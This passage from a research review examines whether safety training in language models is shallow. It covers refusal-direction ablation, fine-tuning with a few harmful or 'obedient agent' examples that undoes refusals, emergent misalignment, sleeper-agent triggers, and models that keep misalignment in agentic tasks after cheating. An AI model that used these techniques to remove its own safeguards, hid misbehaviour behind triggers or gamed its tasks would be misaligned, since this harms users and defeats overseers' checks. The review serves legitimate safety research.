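The marker's effect shows that the model could still refuse deep into its answer. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' result, because the marker puts the model back at the start of a turn, where training taught it to refuse. The marker is also a strong cue that the Assistant is about to speak. Every new reply in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study began with such a cue, which might be one reason assigned characters faded over long conversations.

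The probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about character. A poisoner knows as well as a doctor that poison kills, so a model playing either should represent the harm. One of the tested models, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refused less reliably after the marker even though the probe detected harm almost perfectly. A model needs to recognise harm for many purposes, including predicting what villains do, and a probe can't show which purpose the knowledge serves, so its accuracy doesn't establish what Zhang and colleagues describe as innate safety that their method unlocks.

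### Refusal as a direction

The activations also contain a more direct sign of refusal. A refusal direction is the difference between two averages,

$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$ is the model's mean activation on requests it should refuse and $\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$ is its mean on ordinary requests. The Assistant Axis is a difference of the same kind.

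In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controlled refusal in 13 chat models. Ablating it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Most of their other behaviour stayed the same. The models' refusal training therefore seemed to depend on one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer questions that lack necessary information, and to talk as if the model had a body. The directions were related but distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With the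 safety direction ablated, the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety.

The kinds of refusal nevertheless have a lot in common. Adding any of the 11 directions made three small models refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones, though the style of refusal varied. One direction made a model stress that it isn't human, while another made it say tersely that it was confused. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from all 11 kinds, between 69.5% and 87.1% of the refusals disappeared, depending on the model. Ablating a direction computed from only one kind removed fewer than a fifth in most cases. They conclude that refusals share a common core, along with a range of more specialised features.

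The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Refusal is concentrated enough for a small edit to remove much of it, but it isn't a single switch. Newer models also don't clearly resist such edits better. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found no uniform trend across five pairs of older and newer releases.

### Why refusal is so concentrated

The repetitive openings that Qi and colleagues noticed may help explain why refusal takes up so few directions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. When a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal that begins "I'm sorry", training on it shifts the activations in a direction that makes "I" more likely as the first word. If thousands of refusals begin with the same word, they all shift the activations in roughly the same direction.

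Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank, which roughly counts the directions that hold a substantial share of the variation:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the variation along the $i$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. For the first words that training aims at, this equals one divided by the frequency of the commonest word. It is 1 if every refusal opens in the same way, and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. In the model's activations, the stable rank of refusal was only about 1 to 3.

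To test the explanation, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and he compared the copies once they refused at roughly the same rate. With more varied openings, the stable rank rose and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. This is decent evidence that the variety caused these changes, because only the refusals differed between copies. However, it comes from one very small model, and he thinks varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

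If this explanation holds for larger models, the token evidence and the ablation evidence partly reflect the same training habit. A model whose refusals all begin alike would tend to look shallow on both tests. Treating the results as independent would then overstate the case that safety training is shallow, and a developer might improve both results by varying the wording of refusals, without changing any harmful persona.

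Refusal also seems to be added late in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the base version of OLMo-3 7B with its post-trained version. The post-trained model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model. The directions that represent moral content formed during pre-training, and their similarity before and after post-training was 0.757. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused many harmful requests, so the contrast may be smaller in other models.

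By contrast, the evil persona vector that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in another OLMo-3 model forms early in pre-training. Ablating the refusal direction therefore removes something that post-training largely built, while the harmful characters and the moral knowledge come from an earlier stage. It doesn't give the model a new character or a new reason to do harm.

### Safety built into pre-training

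If refusal is fragile because models learn it late and in few forms, developers could instead build safety into pre-training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this, using published versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 that differ in their training text. One version was trained only on text that a filter had rated safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, labels marking harmful content, or dialogues with refusals, and a final version combined all of these.

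Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after ablation of a refusal direction. The version with all the ingredients lost the fewest refusals. The version with filtered and rewritten text refused the most harmful prompts before ablation, so a developer who only counted refusals would have ranked it first, but it answered many of those prompts afterwards. Adding either labels or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made the refusals more likely to survive ablation.

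Agnihotri and colleagues infer that combining ingredients spreads safety over more of the network. The inference is plausible and fits Labunets's explanation, but they did not measure the spread. They also call training on refusals alone fragile, although none of their safety-pretrained versions used only refusal dialogues. With 50 harmful prompts per model, small differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

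The experiment also counted only refusals. Learning from cautionary stories might make a model's default character more careful, or it might only give the model more ways to decline, and a refusal count can't distinguish the two. The difference seems to matter, because in Minder and colleagues' models, values trained in throughout pre-training survived the ablation of refusal better than refusals did.

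### Losing refusals and keeping the character

A model could fail the ablation test badly and still have the same character in other respects. The best evidence for this comes from Reblitz-Richardson, who ablated a refusal direction in three models and gave each of them 48 moral scenarios to judge:

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Accuracy of moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
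| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

The OLMo and Qwen models stopped refusing altogether, but their moral judgement changed no more than it did after edits in random directions. Llama, however, kept half of its refusals and its moral judgement got clearly worse, whereas random edits of the same size left its accuracy at about 74.7%.

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal uses different information in different models. In OLMo-3, he swapped internal activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping only the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to respond mostly to a narrow signal of harm, so removing that signal leaves the rest of the model's moral knowledge intact. In Llama, refusal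 drew on moral content about as much as judgement did. The sample was too small to firmly establish the gap in OLMo-3, and the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that this is why only Llama's judgement got worse.

Moral judgement is also a limited measure of character. A model that can tell right from wrong in a multiple-choice test may still help a burglar, and after ablation the OLMo and Qwen models complied with the harmful requests. The test can still show that they did not start approving of burglary. A villain persona would probably show up in judgements and advice where nobody expects a refusal, such as what to say to a grieving friend.

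Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested ablation on a task where the unedited models never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. The models acted as a fund's research director and predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the following week. Ablation still made them more optimistic on the same evidence, raising the proportion of predicted rises by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing doubt when they criticised their own decisions.

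So ablation does change the character somewhat. But optimism about shares isn't malice, and the other changes had no consistent direction. Gemma became slightly less confident, while Qwen became more confident. Fafuła compared only edited and unedited models, so some of the shift might come from altering the weights at all rather than from losing refusals. If ablation released a hidden harmful persona, one would expect a more coherent change.

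### Resisting ablation and still playing a villain

The reverse case would be a model that keeps its refusals under ablation but readily takes on a harmful role. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, comes closest. Ablating the most successful direction that Reblitz-Richardson tried turned only 4% of its refusals into coherent answers, so its safety training looks deep by this test. But when he wrote part of the model's reasoning himself, arguing that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied with 6 of 10 requests that it had always refused, and with 5 when he repeated the test.

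Arguments that a request is harmful also made the model refuse 7 out of 7 harmless requests. Its refusals therefore depend on what it concludes while reasoning, which no single direction captures. A role can supply such an argument, as the eco-extremist did in Lu and colleagues' attacks. But Reblitz-Richardson did not give GPT-OSS a role, his samples were small, and writing a model's reasoning is a stronger intervention than a user can normally make in a chat.

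The Qwen3 family may be a less clear example than it first appears. Agnihotri and colleagues found that ablation removed none of the refusals of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while Lu and colleagues' role prompts worked most of the time on a larger Qwen3 model. However, the ablated Qwen3 model in Fafuła's study refused at most 17% of a handful of sensitive prompts, while the original refused nearly all of them. The resistance that Agnihotri's group found may therefore reflect how they carried out the ablation more than how deep the training went.

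Some evidence also suggests how a role could bypass a model's refusal mechanism without removing it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a "compliant" persona in two small models by contrasting instructions to answer everything fully with instructions to evade and withhold. This direction was nearly perpendicular to both the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis. Adding it to Llama 3.1 8B still cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%.

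When Zhong and Li then removed the compliant direction in the layer where they had added it, refusals returned to 96.8%, which is unsurprising because this mostly undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later gives better evidence, because this still restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there restored none. The model had apparently still identified the requests as ones to refuse, and the compliant persona kept this from affecting the answer.

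The fall in refusals overstates how harmful the model became. At least one automatic judge rated 42.2% of the answers under the compliant persona as harmful, while 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, usually because they were incoherent or off topic. Zhong and Li also defined the persona by its willingness to answer, which makes it nearly the opposite of refusing. An unrestricted encyclopedia would fit that definition as well as a criminal would. The result therefore shows that something like a persona can block refusal, without showing that a malicious persona does.

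Refusal doesn't seem to need the Assistant's voice, either. When Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction for that voice from OLMo-3, only one of 100 decisions about harmful requests changed. This fits with Lu and colleagues' finding that models pushed towards the Assistant usually suggested something harmless rather than refusing. So a model can avoid harm by refusing or by being a character who gives decent advice, and ablation tests only refusal.

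Reblitz-Richardson also gave his three models borderline requests under four persona instructions. After ablation, compliance rose to between 95% and 100%, and in OLMo-3 the differences between personas almost vanished. The personas may have differed mainly in how readily they refused, or near-total compliance may have left no room for other differences to show. In either case, a persona test that only counts compliance can't distinguish a villainous persona from an obliging assistant once refusals are gone.

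No published experiment seems to have given a villain's role to an ablated model and compared its character with that of the intact model, or to have tested villain roles on models chosen because they resist ablation. Comparing the ablated and intact models would require questions that neither refuses, such as how to treat a rival at work, and a harmless role as a control. If bringing out the villain took just as many words of prompting after ablation, the proposed measure would be measuring something other than refusal. If it took far fewer, refusals would account for part of the persona's apparent suppression in the intact model.

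## How little further training undoes safety training

Ablating a refusal direction requires finding it first. Fine-tuning requires only a set of examples and access to the weights or to a developer's fine-tuning service, and it can change a model's character as well as its refusals. One measure of how easily fine-tuning undoes safety training is the smallest number of examples, or update steps, that brings a suppressed behaviour back to a chosen rate. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this number, because a different set of examples might have worked sooner.

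### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, made the best-known early measurements. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, and Llama 2 7B chat. They then gave both models 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade changed as follows:

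| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

Training on ten harmful examples took five weight updates for Llama 2 and cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make the models safe. If the chosen rate is 50%, ten examples were enough to reverse the safety training of both models. Fewer may have been enough, since the researchers report no smaller set.

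The obedient character is the most relevant case for a persona test. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told the model it was a totally obedient agent. The prompt alone brought out no answers with the worst grade, so both models would have looked well trained on a prompt test. After fine-tuning on ten conversations in which the model acted as this agent, the same prompt brought out such answers most of the time.

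Harmless data did less damage, but it did some damage in every case the researchers tried. The researchers suggest that the models may lose their safety training as they learn something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. The damage also depended on the training settings, and larger, less stable updates generally made it worse. A measurement of how much further training it takes to undo safety training therefore means little unless the tester reports the data and settings used.

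### Measurements on newer models

Safety training in later open models is still easy to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, mostly by fine-tuning. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. For each model and attack, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most harmful attack, including five with published defences against tampering. In smaller trials, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise Qwen3 32B's score to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B's to 0.93.

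The limit on lost knowledge matters because fine-tuning can also badly damage a model's general abilities. When the researchers looked for the highest harm score regardless of other damage, Qwen3 8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but give little useful help, so counting compliance alone would overstate how much of the old behaviour had come back.

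How deep safety training looks can depend on the strength of the attack. A defence called Booster held Qwen3 8B's harm score to 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model, when the attack was limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Under the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 even with the defence. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred.

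Nearly all these measurements count compliance with harmful requests, so they can't distinguish a model with a harmful persona from an obliging assistant that no longer refuses. That so little further training undoes safety training is therefore strong evidence that refusals are shallow with respect to further training, but weaker evidence about personas.

### A thin change over intact abilities

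Safety training may be easy to undo because fine-tuning adds a small computation on top of abilities that it leaves intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, call this addition a wrapper. In one experiment, they trained small networks to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred one more time than a, so a network could get every answer right by counting a as before and adding one.

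Many of the networks seem to have done something like this. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the networks counted a's well again and became worse at counting b's. A simple classifier could also predict the number of a's from the fine-tuned networks' activations, which shows that they were still computing it.

Safety training could work similarly, adding a refusal in front while leaving the model able to compute a harmful answer. This would fit the evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. But the networks in the experiment had an unusually convenient shortcut. In a related network, larger updates on data without the shortcut did change which letters the network attended to. Fine-tuning can therefore make deeper changes, although the small updates developers typically use make shallow ones more likely.

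### Elasticity

The wrapper account describes what fine-tuning leaves in place, but it doesn't predict how much further training is needed to reverse a given amount of fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that this depends on the relative sizes of the datasets. They call a model elastic if some dataset much smaller than the one used for alignment can return it to within a set distance of its original behaviour. This is close to defining an elastic model as one whose alignment takes little training to reverse.

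Their theorem treats the model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Let $D_1$ be the pre-training data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. Let $\gamma_i$ measure how badly the model compresses dataset $i$, adjusted so that different datasets are comparable. As the new data grows, both $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ rise, and

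$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1, \qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, training on new data worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which stands for the larger dataset, stretches less.

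The theorem gives a reason for safety training to wear off before general knowledge does. It doesn't show that the model returns to its pre-trained behaviour, because the fit to both datasets gets worse. It also treats the three datasets as one collection that the model compresses together, but developers train on them in sequence, so the most recent data may have more influence than its size suggests. The proof also assumes that the data follows a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption its main theoretical limitation.

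They tested the idea in two ways. First, they fine-tuned three Llama models on ordinary instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, and saved three snapshots along the way. They then trained later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. But the gap was often small for safe answers, such as 0.2845 against 0.2883 between the first and last snapshots of Llama 2 7B. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so earlier snapshots might have written text that was easier to fit.

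The second test is more relevant to depth. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. If this holds generally, a developer who adds more safety data of the same kind could reduce the amount of further training needed to undo the model's safety, and a tester would conclude that the added data had made that safety shallower.

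The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so it isn't specific to safety. That supports a general theory like elasticity, but part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Larger models tend to learn new material from fewer examples, which could speed up the decline without any pull towards pre-training. The later levelling-off doesn't require such a pull either, since most learning curves eventually flatten.

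### Models that never learned the material

If safety training is easy to undo because models retain so much from pre-training, leaving material out of pre-training should make it harder to undo. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents on such topics. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, and filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

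The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on scientific text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtering held up far better than safeguards added after pre-training, which earlier work had usually broken within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

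However, the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. They did well on 1,000 multiple-choice questions when given the abstract of the relevant paper. A test that only used prompts containing the material would have missed the difference that filtering made. The questions tested a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the models had no instruction training, so the result doesn't show how much effort it would take to undo a commercial chatbot's safeguards.

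O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering would work as well for a harmful persona. They tested other researchers' models that had been pre-trained on text with toxic and harmful content removed, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They attribute this to the fact that a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge, while precise facts come from a small number of documents. A model can probably work out how to be cruel from what it knows about kindness and pain, even though it can't work out an obscure laboratory result from general reading. A little fine-tuning may therefore be enough to restore a harmful persona even if its most obvious sources never appeared in the pre-training data.

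### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce a broadly harmful character that does not appear in the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved harmfully in conversations unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code requested for educational purposes. Because the code's apparent purpose mattered, many researchers describe the result as a change of persona.

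*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code also lowered alignment scores in newer models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that training on chemistry answers from StackOverflow also made models broadly misaligned, and that the most downvoted answers had a stronger effect. Because people wrote those answers, the effect is less likely to depend on hidden traces of a model's character in synthetic data.

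*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that this harmful character comes back because fine-tuning erodes safety training, but an OpenAI experiment counts against a simple version of this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not generally misaligned. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it about as misaligned as it made the safety-trained version.

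A model with no safety training to lose thus changed in much the same way. Fine-tuning may have weakened the helpful character both versions had learned, or taught both a new one. Either way, safety training in this experiment gave little protection against emergent misalignment, and the size of the effect was no guide to whether a model had received any. This is a serious problem for using the return of a harmful persona under fine-tuning as a measure of safety training in particular.

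### How far a trained persona spreads

The models that Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned were most evil on questions that resembled the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less evil the farther a question was from that data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one stored harmful persona, because such a persona should make a model harmful to a similar extent on every subject.

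The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li, Dai and colleagues also extracted a misalignment direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Ablating it from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. The two kinds of training therefore seem to have produced different changes rather than the same evil persona.

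The spread also follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to show an unsafe or a sycophantic persona on one subject. They then measured how often the persona appeared on that subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, and on others, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates approximately followed

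$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches out rates near 0% and 100% so that the relationship becomes a straight line. Here $\alpha$ is the line's intercept, not a persona's prior weight. With illustrative values of $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe DIY advice about 16% of the time. If its medical advice were unsafe 98% of the time, its DIY advice would be unsafe about half the time.

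For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis, one line fitted all five models well, accounting for at least 90% of the variation. Changes such as longer training mostly moved a model along the line without changing the slope. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. There were also clear exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

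The five models mostly shared the same lines, even though they come from several developers whose safety training presumably differed. How far unsafe advice spreads therefore seems to depend more on which two subjects are involved than on how the developer trained the model. A tester could use the line to estimate harm on subjects the test didn't cover, but its slope is probably a poor measure of the depth of safety training. Tests on ordinary questions would also miss a persona that appears only after a trigger.

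Sycophancy behaved much like a single persona. It appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. How far unsafe advice spread to new subjects did depend on the layers. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A model could therefore learn to give dangerous medical advice while staying fairly safe on DIY, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning either activates a single unsafe persona or doesn't.

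### A surviving persona or a fast learner

A model that becomes harmful after ten examples may have kept a harmful persona, or it may just learn quickly. To distinguish the two, a tester needs to know how fast a similar model learns the behaviour if it never had it. Let $T_{\text{suppressed}}$ be the number of steps the tested model needs, and $T_{\text{never}}$ the number for the model without that history. The saving is

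$$1-\frac{T_{\text{suppressed}}}{T_{\text{never}}}.$$

A saving near zero would mean that the earlier learning left nothing that speeds up relearning, while a saving near one would mean that most of what the behaviour requires was still there.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an especially well-controlled version of this comparison. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

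Since the first two models gave nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, the difference must have come from something in the weights that was not visible in those outputs. This is strong evidence that a behaviour can disappear from a model's answers while much of the ability remains. It also suggests a remedy, because training a new network to copy a suppressed model's outputs did not transfer most of the hidden ability. But Korean is a large body of knowledge, and a model may need to learn far less to talk like a villain.

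Models sometimes relearn a lost ability only modestly faster than other models learn it for the first time. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had switched from German to another language relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never learned it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from a third language, so the advantage did not come merely from having changed languages before. A tester who saw only the models relearning German could not have known that most of the speed was ordinary learning.

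Comparing against a control can reverse the conclusion. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned a category with controls retrained without it. After 50 relearning updates, the unlearned models produced more of the forgotten category than the controls for celebrity photographs, but less for handwritten digits. So the digit models' partial recovery was not evidence that the category had survived unlearning.

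Jain and colleagues ran the experiment closest to testing a persona, using small models that write children's stories. They trained models to write stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop using twists, and then trained them to use twists again. The control model had never been trained on stories with twists. Before the final training, two of the fine-tuned models and the control all used twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the two models had reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, all three were between 75% and 81%.

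This suggests that the knowledge survived, but the sample was probably small. Nearly all the reported percentages are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each figure probably comes from about 16 stories, too few to distinguish 44% from 31%. The training loss is stronger evidence. The suppressed models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

The same control would be hard to build for a cruel persona in a commercial model, because the developer would have to pre-train a second model on data without cruel characters or the knowledge needed to construct one. An easier substitute, as with many-shot prompts, is to train the same model on an equally unusual but harmless character and compare how quickly it adopts each one.

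Another comparison is with the base model, which has had pre-training but no safety training. Hossain and colleagues attacked both versions of several models. The post-trained Qwen3 4B had an average harm score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, so some effect of post-training may have survived. In Llama 3, the post-trained versions usually ended up more harmful than the base versions. They refused about as often but wrote better answers to the harmful requests.

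## Experiments in which a persona was planted or deliberately removed

A control model that had never read about cruel characters would be hard to build. Researchers can instead add a harmful behaviour to a model, or try to remove one, and check whether a prompt test correctly detects its presence or absence. These experiments come closest to calibrating the proposed measure, because the researchers know which behaviour they added or tried to remove.

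### Triggers planted on purpose

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular cue appears in the prompt. The cue can look harmless, such as the current year in a system prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). The models passed standard safety evaluations, and according to *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), the hidden behaviour also survived human-feedback training and adversarial training, which uses prompts written to provoke bad behaviour.

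The trigger is a year, which is only four digits long, so the behaviour is very easy to reach if reachability means the shortest prompt that works. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never find it, and the proposed measure reflects only the prompts that testers find. A model can therefore score well on ordinary prompts even when a harmful behaviour is fully present.

### Bad data mixed with good

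Sleeper agents are deliberately trained to hide a behaviour until a trigger appears, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that similar triggers can arise by accident. They studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data. They tested three remedies that other researchers had proposed: mixing the bad data with good data, training on good conduct afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", a hundred times each, both with and without a cue that resembled the bad training data.

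| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned answers, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | a fishing trip | 0% → 8.7% (one question) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | answer as a Python string | under 0.4% → 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | answer as a Python string | under 2.1% → 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | answer as a Python string | near 0% → 0.41% |
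| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | preparing class materials | near 0% → 7.1% |

In the recipe data, the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not drop. But it gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of requests for a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of the plain questions too, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, so the cue did not fully hide its misalignment.

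A few words about fishing were enough to bring out the persona here, but a tester would have had to guess that topic, because nothing about the finished model points to it. The developer of a commercial model has an advantage over an outside tester because it can at least search the training data for likely cues.

Even a tester who knows the cue can't reliably tell from the rate how much bad data the model saw. As the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%, GPT-4o's rate under the coding cue rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 31.2% to 43.3%. On some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and further training runs confirmed that this was not noise. A score based on one or two questions could therefore rank a model trained on less insecure code as worse than one trained on more.

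### Training on good conduct afterwards

The remedy closest to ordinary safety training worked best. After training on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times its rate without the cue. That is roughly ten of 2,400 answers, with a hundred answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained models. An effect this small is weak support for the idea that later training merely moves misbehaviour behind a trigger, though Dubiński and colleagues present it as a hidden failure and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

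The cue also had an effect before any remedy was applied. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to plain questions and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled coding work. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the remedies act mainly on the general ones. This would explain why scores on plain questions improve so quickly.

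In a more worrying case, from a realistic training pipeline, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training in chat-like conversations to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The cue was agentic work itself, which users would supply constantly without meaning to. A persona test that consists only of conversation would miss the remaining misalignment.

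### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes developers can't filter bad behaviour out of their data, because the same examples teach something useful. In inoculation prompting, they instruct the model to behave badly during training, for example with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave the instruction out afterwards. The instruction already makes the bad answers likely, so fitting the examples requires less change to the model's default behaviour. In the mixture theory's terms, the prompt is evidence for the harmful persona, so the persona's prior weight doesn't have to rise for the model to fit the data.

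Inoculation prompting depends on the persona being easy to bring out with a prompt. In a toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), how strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training predicted the effect of training with that prompt. The method works poorly when the model refuses the instruction or can't carry it out. The ease of bringing out a persona can thus help developers keep it out of the model's default behaviour, which is a problem for a measure that counts this ease only as a fault.

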